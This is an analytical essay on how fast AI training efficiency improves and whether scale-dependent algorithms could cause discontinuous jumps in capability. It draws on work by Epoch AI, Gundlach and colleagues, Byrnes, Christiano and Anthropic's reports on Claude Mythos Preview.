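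Amodei compares V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's" to train and which he treats as 7 to 10 months older. He estimates that cheaper hardware, better engineering and better algorithms together cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance about fourfold a year. A model as good as Sonnet should therefore have cost a quarter to a third as much by January 2025, when he was writing. He also judges V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, meaning that half their effective compute would have been enough to match it. A cost eight times lower (four times two) would therefore have been "totally normal", and he concludes that V3 was on trend at best.

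The eightfold figure assumes a full year of falling costs, but Amodei's own dates give only 7 to 10 months. Over that time, a fourfold yearly fall gives a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, and doubling that gives 4.5 to 6.3. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute at 1 to 4 × 10^25 operations, about 3 to 13 times V3's. This range is consistent with Amodei's account but too wide to confirm it, and the Sonnet estimate is speculative.

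V3 looks more remarkable beside Llama 3 405B, an open model that Meta had released only five months earlier. Epoch AI found that V3 matched or beat it with about a tenth of the compute, a reduction that should take about two years if efficiency triples each year. The gap was probably this large because Meta was behind the best available methods. In its account of R1's training, Epoch AI notes that the smaller Llama 3 70B lacked many of V3's key architectural innovations. It also estimates that DeepSeek was itself about six months behind the leading American laboratories in software efficiency, so V3 was not ahead of the field as a whole.

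This conclusion relies heavily on information that outsiders cannot see. Amodei's factor of two is a judgement based partly on Anthropic's internal tests. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for restrictions on chip exports to China. But DeepSeek's publications from 2024 also suggest steady improvement. About six months before V3 came out, DeepSeek's paper on V2 had already described V3's method for reducing the memory needed to process long texts. In Amodei's view, the novelty was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost.

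### Repeated doublings

After a one-off gain, the next improvement costs as many further multiplications of effective compute as before. Chien-Ping Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, calculates what happens if a developer's physical resources stay fixed and only efficiency improves. The developer runs a cluster at constant power, and efficiency doubles γ times a year. The loss after t years, relative to the loss after an initial year of training, is

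R(t) = (1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ·ln 2))^(−α),

where α is the scaling exponent. The fraction is the compute added over the t years, measured in units of the first year's compute. Lu's efficiency is the amount of computing work done per unit of energy, so it includes better chips as well as better software.

In Lu's example, the exponent is 0.048, close to that of Kaplan and colleagues, and cutting the loss from 1.0 to 0.68 takes about 3,000 times the first year's compute. Without efficiency gains, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need to run for about 3,000 years, and finishing in one year would take about 300 million chips. If efficiency doubles every two years, the historical pace of Moore's Law for transistors on a chip, the time falls to about 20 years. If it doubles every six months, the formula gives about six years.

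A single tenfold efficiency gain at the start saves the most years when later progress is slowest, but only repeated gains bring the target within practical reach. With no further improvement, the single gain cuts the wait from 3,000 years to about 300, which is still impractically long. If efficiency doubles every two years, it cuts the wait from 20 years to about 13.5, and if efficiency doubles every six months, it saves only about 1.7 years. In the last two cases, the saving in years is log(10)/log(G), where G is the factor by which efficiency grows each year.

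Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, allows for irreducible loss and concludes that repeated efficiency doublings are "not optional". That conclusion holds only if physical resources stay roughly constant, but AI companies have multiplied their training compute, which can sustain progress for as long as they can afford it. Lu argues more broadly that diminishing returns appear in practice as a rising burden of money, power and hardware, and that efficiency gains keep this burden manageable.

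If physical compute grows more slowly, efficiency must improve faster to keep effective compute growing at the same rate. Suppose developers want effective compute to grow twelvefold a year. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency must improve threefold. If physical compute grows only 2.5-fold, efficiency must improve 4.8-fold, and a discovery that improves efficiency tenfold would provide about eighteen months of that improvement. If physical compute doesn't grow, the same discovery would last eleven months, after which developers would need another of nearly the same size.

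## Efficiency gains that grow or shrink with scale

A multiplier is the same at every scale if the old and new methods have the same scaling exponent. If the exponents differ, the multiplier depends on how much compute a developer has, and therefore on when someone makes the discovery.

### Two curves with different exponents

Suppose that reducible loss is a power law in compute under both methods, with exponent a₁ for the old method and a₂ for the new one:

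old: R = (K₁/C)^a₁, new: R = (K₂/C)^a₂.

Setting the old method's loss with compute C equal to the new method's loss with compute C/f gives

(K₁/C)^a₁ = (K₂·f/C)^a₂,

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (K₁^(a₁/a₂) / K₂) · C^(1 − a₁/a₂).

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and f is a constant. If the new curve is steeper (a₂ is larger), f grows with compute. If the new curve is shallower, f shrinks and eventually falls below one, where the new method needs more compute than the old one.

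In this formula, C is the old method's budget. A developer with a data centre of fixed size instead needs to know the multiplier at the new method's budget, where f grows as that budget raised to the power a₂/a₁ − 1. For example, suppose the exponents are 0.05 and 0.10 and the two methods perform equally well at 10^18 operations. With 10^20 operations, the new method performs as well as the old one would with 10^22, so the multiplier is 100. In this example, the multiplier grows in proportion to the new method's budget and as the square root of the old method's budget.

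If the old method stops improving at a loss that the new method can beat, no amount of compute will make the old method match the new one, so the multiplier has no finite value.

### Components tested one at a time

The best evidence on whether real gains depend on scale comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that better algorithms cut the compute needed for language models about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component of a model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. They ran these on a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

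The individual gains were small. Moving a normalisation step earlier in each layer multiplied efficiency by 1.87, and a better optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) multiplied it by 1.67. A newer way of encoding word order gave a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Different schedules for training step size changed efficiency by less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, but multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Undoing four changes made since 2017 together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, while multiplying their separate effects gives 3.55. The size of this shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7 rather than 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suspect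 that removing one part from a system built around it does more damage than replacing all the parts together. If so, six separately measured gains of 1.2 may combine to give less than the threefold gain found by multiplying them.

### The Transformer and the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at sizes up to 29 million parameters for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each kind, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula above, the Transformer's multiplier grows as C^0.28 if C is the LSTM's compute, or about C^0.39 if C is the Transformer's.

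The efficiency gain grew within the measured range. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Extrapolating the curves to the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77.

A "retro" Transformer without the four later changes had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so Gundlach and colleagues treat those changes as scale-independent. This is a reasonable approximation over the range they tested, but the small difference in exponents would still raise the multiplier by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, or about 60% over five tenfold increases.

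### Dividing compute between parameters and data

The second scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that the two should grow at about the same rate. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the 2020 rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

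Gundlach and colleagues calculated the efficiency gained by switching from the older rule, assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct. By their equation, the multiplier is about 1.1 at 10^18 operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and nearly 50 at 10^25. At large compute budgets, a model that follows the older rule has too little data, and its reducible loss falls with an exponent of about 0.076 instead of 0.154, so the multiplier grows as C^0.51. The mistake made little difference at the scale of the experiments that produced it, which helps explain why it went unnoticed.

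### Most of the reconstructed gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate the total gain at 2023 compute levels, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 operations. The table gives shares of the logarithm of the total gain because the individual gains multiply.

| Source of the gain | Multiplier in 2023 | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
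| Better division between parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. At 10^16 operations, the same calculation gives a total gain of only about 20-fold. A developer with a small budget therefore gained far less from a decade of research than one at the frontier. Much of the apparent progress came from rising budgets, which increased the advantage of methods researchers had already found.

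This also makes the rate of progress depend on which model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same methods. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

The scale-independent share may be even smaller than 12%. Most of the 2.6 in the table comes from a constant factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. The estimated gain is a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations in one study and 20 at 10^20 in the other. The estimates disagree badly, but if the gain does grow with scale, only a factor of about 1.3 in the reconstruction is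 scale-independent.

### An extrapolation over five orders of magnitude

The largest models in these experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 come from extrapolating the curves by nearly five orders of magnitude. The fits are tight, but the effect of a small error in an exponent grows over that range. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain, so their large share is a safer conclusion than the figure of 3,360.

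Tuning is a bigger worry than statistical error. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and hardly anyone has tried this with LSTMs. Better tuning might make the LSTM's curve steeper and shrink the gap. The training passages were also only 128 tokens long, far shorter than the texts that current models process. Earlier research gives mixed support. A study of speech models also found steeper curves for Transformers, but other studies found that changing the architecture or optimizer barely affected the exponent.

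The reconstruction also assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule for dividing compute, which is unclear for many models. It leaves out better data and tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens), and its total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 it was meant to explain. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but they don't establish how large that advantage is at the frontier.

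### Gains that fade

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already classified methods as compute-dependent or compute-independent. They trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 at two sizes and measured the multiplier for each of several changes.

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
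| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query and sparse attention are versions of attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates each token to others, that use less compute or memory. Both made the smaller model less efficient and had little net effect on the larger one's efficiency, so Sanderson and colleagues class them as compute-dependent. They class the other changes as compute-independent because they helped at both sizes. But the combined gain from those changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so a method that helps at every scale tested can still have a multiplier that is far from constant.

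Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped at 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in a full run. The multiplier of 0.96 for the larger model with sparse attention is also inconsistent with its loss. That model reached a lower loss than the unmodified model in the same number of steps, so its multiplier should be above one.

A more careful test also found a gain that shrank with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the usual choice for language models, after tuning each one thoroughly. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at training models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Developers of new optimizers had often reported that theirs trained models twice as fast, but many of those claims relied on comparisons with a poorly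 tuned AdamW. In one widely used AdamW recipe, correcting the learning rate alone doubled the training speed of a small model.

Part of this fading may come from tuning. A training setting that is right for a small model can be wrong for a large one, which makes a constant gain appear to shrink. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that three of the newer optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when a set of rules was used to adjust the settings as models grew. Neither study went beyond 1.4 billion parameters, so whether the gains hold at the frontier remains an open question. The developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, did judge one of the new optimizers good enough to use.

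Filtering training data may be a clearer case of a gain that shrinks with scale. Forethought cites a study in which removing low-quality text helped at small training budgets but did harm at large ones, where it eventually became best not to filter at all. A laboratory that tested such a method only on small models would expect a jump at larger scale but see either no improvement or worse results.

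### A steep curve found late

If the multiplier instead grows with scale, a discovery can turn out to be much larger than its early tests suggest. The size of the jump then depends on how long the discovery takes. Ord ends his Forethought essay by suggesting that AI capabilities might jump if someone found a learning architecture with much stronger returns to scale and then ran it in data centres that were already built.

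Suppose a steeper method performs as well as the old one at some training budget, and above that budget its multiplier grows as C^0.42, where C is the new method's compute. This is slightly faster than the C^0.39 implied by the Transformer and LSTM curves. If someone discovers the method when training budgets are at the point where the two methods are equal, progress speeds up without a jump, because each further tenfold increase in compute is worth 1.42 tenfold increases on the old curve. If they discover it after budgets have grown by another seven orders of magnitude, the multiplier is 10^(0.42 × 7), or about 900, and the developer gets all of it in the first full-sized run.

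At fivefold growth a year, seven orders of magnitude take ten years. Each year of delay nearly doubles the multiplier. Forethought makes the same point with the example of a method that would give a 3x gain today and a 100x gain if found later, when budgets were larger.

The table shows how many years of progress such late discoveries equal, using the earlier formula log(f)/log(G). It also includes a much steeper method, whose exponent is twice the old method's, so f grows in direct proportion to compute.

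| Growth in budgets beyond parity | Multiplier if f grows as C^0.42 | Years at G = 12 | Years at G = 3 | Multiplier if f grows as C | Years at G = 12 | Years at G = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 18 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | about 130 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 100,000 | 4.6 | 10.5 |
| 7 orders of magnitude | about 900 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 10 million | 6.5 | 14.7 |

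With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, none of these discoveries reaches the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. If physical compute stops growing (G = 3), two reach it, but only with the doubled exponent. A 900-fold gain would still add about 1.15 units on the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and it could arrive in a single model.

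In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, expects something far more extreme. He thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence, but that a more brain-like learning algorithm will. He notes that the scaling curves for LSTMs and Transformers already differ, so today's curves may be a poor guide to the next method. He guesses that training a system to human level would take roughly 2 × 10^22 operations, about a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. A training run of 10^26 operations, which Forethought says is about the current scale, would use 5,000 times as much.

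Byrnes accepts that valuable methods rarely stay undiscovered for long when large profits are at stake, but he gives examples of simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases. His main evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, a learning system that works and that nobody yet understands. The cortex is a good reason to believe that better learning algorithms exist, but it's much weaker evidence about how much compute they need, and Byrnes says he doesn't defend his estimate in the essay.

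### Weaker versions first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has long argued against expecting such jumps, because a worse version of something is usually easier to build and usually comes first. A method that improves faster than its rivals tends to start behind them, catch up, and then pull ahead. Progress speeds up after the method overtakes its rivals, but performance doesn't jump at that point. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

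In the terms used here, Christiano expects people to find a steep curve near the point of parity, or to find a poor version of it whose multiplier is still small. A reply under Byrnes's essay applies this to brain-like AI. Long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip, someone would run a less efficient version of the same method, perhaps combined with language models, on a huge cluster. That earlier system would already be powerful, so the single-chip system would not appear in an unprepared world.

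Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck kept the new method from becoming superintelligent for years after it first becomes impressive, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be. He expects the transition to take between zero and thirty person-years of research. An early version could also be so far behind language models that few people invest in it, which would leave many easy improvements still to be made when it catches up.

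The Transformer gives some support to both sides. A weaker version came first, when Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to an LSTM-like translation system in 2014, three years before the Transformer kept attention without the older network. The Transformer then brought a sizeable gain at once. Sanderson and colleagues cite compute figures from the original 2017 paper, in which a Transformer using 3.3 × 10^18 operations did at least as well at English-to-German translation as an earlier model using 7.7 × 10^19. From this and a similar comparison, they estimate a multiplier of 20 to 50. At G = 12, that would equal 1.2 to 1.6 years of progress, although the growth rate at the time may have been different.

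The rest of the Transformer's advantage arrived gradually, not in a single jump, because it grew only as fast as companies could raise money and build data centres. The larger of the two 2017 models used 2.3 × 10^19 operations, and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, used about 2 × 10^25. According to the fitted exponents, the multiplier over an LSTM grew another 200-fold between those two scales.

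But the Transformer was discovered early, before the data centres needed to scale it up had been built, and a later discovery would not have to wait for them. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that a laboratory which found a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enormous amounts of compute. This is the best answer to Christiano, because the Transformer's gains were spread out mainly by the time it took to scale up.

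Other delays would remain. Developers took two years to correct the 2020 rule for dividing compute, and Gundlach and colleagues' equation implies that a developer still using that rule at 10^25 operations would waste about 98% of the compute budget. The first large run of a new architecture could easily contain a similar mistake. The method would also have to suit the chips already in data centres. The Transformer succeeded partly because it processes all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits modern chips much better than the LSTM's step-by-step reading.

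How late a method can be discovered also depends on how easily researchers notice its advantage. Forethought argues that growing budgets make a steep method harder to miss. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a terrible implementation might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. But someone must first try the method at a large enough scale. Researchers usually test ideas on small models, where a steep method may look mediocre or even harmful, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that laboratories could discard such methods before testing them with more compute. A late jump is most plausible for a method that looks bad in small tests, works on existing hardware and needs little tuning at full scale. The Transformer did not look bad in small tests, and it was already well ahead of its rivals in its first published tests.

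## How fast efficiency improves and whether jumps appear in the record

The conversion from multipliers to years has so far used software gains of threefold and tenfold a year. Researchers infer such figures from released models, and the results depend heavily on the method.

### Estimates of yearly software progress

Ho's February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI collects the main estimates. These estimates include gains from better data as well as better algorithms, since either can reduce the compute needed for a given result. A 2024 study by Ho and others produced the threefold figure that many later forecasts rely on. Three more estimates followed in 2025, in the Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues, the time-horizon study by Whitfill and colleagues, and an analysis by Aaron Scher.

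| Estimate | Method | Yearly multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 (pre-training only) | Both methods | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main estimate | Statistical model | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple regression | Statistical model | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | Lines on a graph | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines on a graph | 16 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
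| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho's own guess, 2026 (all training) | Judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The simpler method, which Ho calls "lines on a graph", picks a narrow band of capability, finds the models that reached it over the years, and measures how fast their training compute fell. It assumes little about the shape of the scaling curve, but few models fall within any one band, so one unusual pair can dominate the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Ho treats such results as outliers and gives more weight to the median across many bands.

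The statistical method fits an equation that links capability, compute and date. It amounts to rearranging the earlier formula for yearly progress:

yearly growth of efficiency = (yearly gain in capability / b) − yearly growth of compute,

with both growth rates in orders of magnitude. Whatever improvement compute cannot explain counts as software. A rough calculation shows how much then depends on b, the gain from each tenfold of compute. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 by 2.4 years and scored 1.05 units higher on the ability scale of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations, a difference of half an order of magnitude. If a tenfold adds 0.39 units, the gain corresponds to 2.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Software must then have supplied the other 2.2, which is about a factor of 8 a year. With the steepest of the three LLaMA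 slopes (0.46), the answer drops to 5.5, and with the shallowest (0.28) it rises to 23.

Each method has further biases. Ho assumed in one statistical model that all laboratories had equally good software on any given date, which is plainly false. Whitfill argues that this assumption could distort the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the estimate. Companies also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which makes software progress look faster than it is on unmeasured tasks, though Ho thinks the effect is modest.

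Most of the estimates capture little of the progress in post-training, the later stages that include training for reasoning, because companies rarely disclose how much compute those stages take. This omission biases the estimates downward. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models were about ten times as efficient as their predecessors on science and mathematics benchmarks. According to a 2023 study by Tom Davidson and others, a single post-training technique has usually improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. Ho's own guess of tenfold a year is meant to include post-training.

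Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes the measured rates harder to interpret. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. On a graph this looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold, because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If the largest run so far used 10^25 operations, distillation can reproduce that model's abilities with much less compute, but it doesn't let anyone reach higher abilities with 10^25 operations. A yearly rate that includes distilled models therefore overstates how fast the best model would improve on a fixed compute budget.

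Despite all this, Ho thinks "several times per year" reasonably describes the rate, because different approaches give similar estimates. Individual cases also fit. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute. Converting that gain using the slope for earlier GPT models implies that efficiency improved 2 to 5 times per year.

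GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved threefold a year, software would have become about 700 times as efficient in that time. At tenfold a year, it would have become about a million times as efficient. Ho finds it hard to believe that better algorithms account for a millionfold gain, because the two models are built in broadly similar ways.

### Algorithms, engineering and data

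Steven Byrnes tried to check the large numbers by listing the improvements that might account for them. His post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, concludes that the core learning algorithm has become perhaps ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% more efficient each year, not counting the Transformer or the Chinchilla correction.

The tenfold figure has three parts. Mixture-of-experts designs contribute a factor of two or three. Five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together contribute a factor of less than 1.5, and Byrnes allows another factor of two for improvements they left out. He first guessed a total of 3 to 5 and raised it after readers objected. He says he has never trained a language model, and he wrote the post quickly. The total is also low partly because he puts methods that made long texts practical to process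 in a separate category, which he considers very important but can't quantify.

Engineering work also gets its own category. Programmers keep finding ways to run the same training faster on the same chips, and Byrnes thinks this can speed up a hasty first version as much as twentyfold. But the gains are limited for any given set-up, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and a number cannot take up less than one bit. New hardware then creates new problems to solve. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because of the extra communication between them. If its engineers get back to 60%, they have made a 1.5-fold improvement but only restored the original efficiency. Counting both the extra chips and the 1.5-fold improvement would therefore overestimate the growth of effective compute.

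Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of a fourfold yearly improvement rests on this kind of double counting. That rate would compound to a thousands-fold improvement over seven years. Amodei's figure includes cheaper hardware, but if hardware improves by 30% a year, removing it still leaves about threefold a year, or roughly 2,600-fold over seven years. Some readers of the post suggested that Amodei meant only the current rate and that progress had been slower before. Byrnes doubts that this accounts for the whole discrepancy.

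A recent training run offers a useful check. The nanochat project of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. By Karpathy's estimate, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests a plausible breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
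| Engineering | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

The individual factors are guesses, but the total is a real saving. Excluding hardware leaves a hundredfold gain from software, or a factor of about 1.9 per year. Excluding data as well leaves a 12.5-fold gain, or about 1.4 per year. Both rates are below every central estimate in the earlier table. But the comparison uses small models, at a scale where the Chinchilla correction makes little difference, and leaves out post-training, so software has probably improved faster than this at the frontier.

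Data is the largest software item in the breakdown. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat was trained on curated educational text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the same is true across the field. As Ho summarises the case, developers used to train on raw web text and now use heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Microsoft's Phi models, which relied heavily on synthetic text, performed well for their size. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

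Ho finds the argument persuasive but incomplete. Some researchers tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and still found very fast progress. In an earlier attempt to break down software progress, Ho and his co-authors attributed most of it to more efficient use of data, but the margins of error were wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Better data does explain why capabilities kept improving over the year to February 2026 even though training compute grew little, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot easily explain.

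A single multiplier also may not describe efficiency gains from better data, because these gains can depend on the task as well as on compute. Text selected for reasoning tasks may improve scores on those tasks without making a model much better at predicting ordinary web text. The same data may therefore have a large efficiency multiplier on one benchmark and a multiplier close to 1 on another.

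Byrnes's tenfold total covers the core improvements between 2018 and 2026, apart from Chinchilla. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about eleven months of growth. So if a single laboratory had discovered all of these improvements on the same day, the field would have jumped forward by less than a year. Byrnes takes the low total as weak evidence that researchers quickly approach the limit of what one kind of system can do with the available data and hardware. This fits his expectation that a big jump will come from a different kind of system.

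### Jumps in older technologies

Other technologies give some idea of how often large jumps happen. AI Impacts studied 38 trends from 21 areas, such as bridge spans and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found ten events that produced a robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps.

The largest jumps usually came from a new way of doing something. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put message speed about 2,085 years ahead of trend, since messages had previously crossed by ship. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight. In 1987, a new ceramic material raised the highest known superconducting temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the previous rate.

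These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts deliberately picked technologies that looked likely to have had them. It describes its results as a loose upper bound. Even so, only 32% of the trends contained a large and robust jump, and on average 1.4% of new data points produced one. Such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend, so most progress came from steady improvement.

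Some of the same events also changed the pace of progress. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 discovery. The printing press cut the doubling time of European book production from 104 years to 43. A new method can therefore cause both a jump and faster progress afterward, so it is risky to assume that progress will return to its old pace after a large jump.

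Neither of the two AI cases in the survey shows a jump of ten or more years of progress. The best chess program ratings rose without such a jump from 1984 to 2018. The other case is AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and began the modern boom in deep learning. The AlexNet result is weak evidence because the contest had only two years of earlier data for estimating a trend. It does show that a discovery can transform a field without a ten-year jump on the measure that made it famous.

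### The acceleration of 2024

For language models, the clearest change in the record is that progress sped up. Epoch AI took the best ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and compared the fit of a single straight line with that of two lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

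The exact figures are uncertain because only 17 models set a new record in those four years. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the break. Two lines scored better than one in 80 to 90% of the resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity. The analysis did not test a curve that speeds up gradually, so it is stronger evidence that progress got faster than that the change was sudden.

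Epoch AI's later study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), also tested gradual curves. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and scored each kind on how well it predicted later models' results from those of earlier models. Progress had sped up on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a jump up to the reasoning models' line and then improvement two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the current rate of progress remains uncertain.

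WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for much. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

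An efficiency multiplier captures only part of this change. Reasoning models use more compute each time they run, and developers began to spend more on reinforcement learning. The gains therefore came partly from extra inputs and partly from a new way to turn compute into capability.

The 2024 acceleration still moved the frontier further than most one-off gains would. At the fitted rates, twenty months of faster progress put the best model of December 2025 about 12 points above the old trend, or 17 months of progress at the old rate. That lead accumulated over many models, each only slightly better than a forecaster would have expected from the previous year's pace.

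### Claude Mythos Preview

A more abrupt rise came two years later. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners because the model can find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which adds many internal benchmarks. A line through its earlier frontier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rises by 13.6 points a year. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (a safety report published with the model), the company puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line, which is about five months of progress at that rate.

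Five months is far short of a moderate discontinuity. The earlier formula, m = G^(years), converts that lead into a multiplier on effective compute. If effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, being five months ahead takes about three times the expected amount. At threefold yearly growth it takes 1.6 times the expected amount, and at fiftyfold about 5 times. A better method or a larger training run could supply that increase.

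Anthropic also tested whether the pace of progress had changed. It split its record at one of the three models before Mythos Preview and fitted a line to each part. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the split. Anthropic notes that its error bars are large, partly because most of its benchmarks are too easy to measure a model at this level precisely.

This test cannot separate a step from a lasting change of pace. Suppose that progress continues at b points a year and one model adds a single jump of s points. If the later part of the record covers T years, the ratio of slopes is roughly

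1 + s / (b·T).

The same jump looks like a sharper acceleration when measured over a shorter period. Mythos Preview came out about four and a half months after Opus 4.5 and two months after Opus 4.6. With s = 5.8 and b = 13.6, the formula gives a ratio of about 2.2 for a split at Opus 4.5 and 3.6 for a split at Opus 4.6. So a one-off jump would produce much the same range of ratios as Anthropic found, even with no change in the underlying pace.

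Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that AI models had not helped them significantly. Outsiders cannot check this because the company keeps the details secret, though it gave some external reviewers more information.

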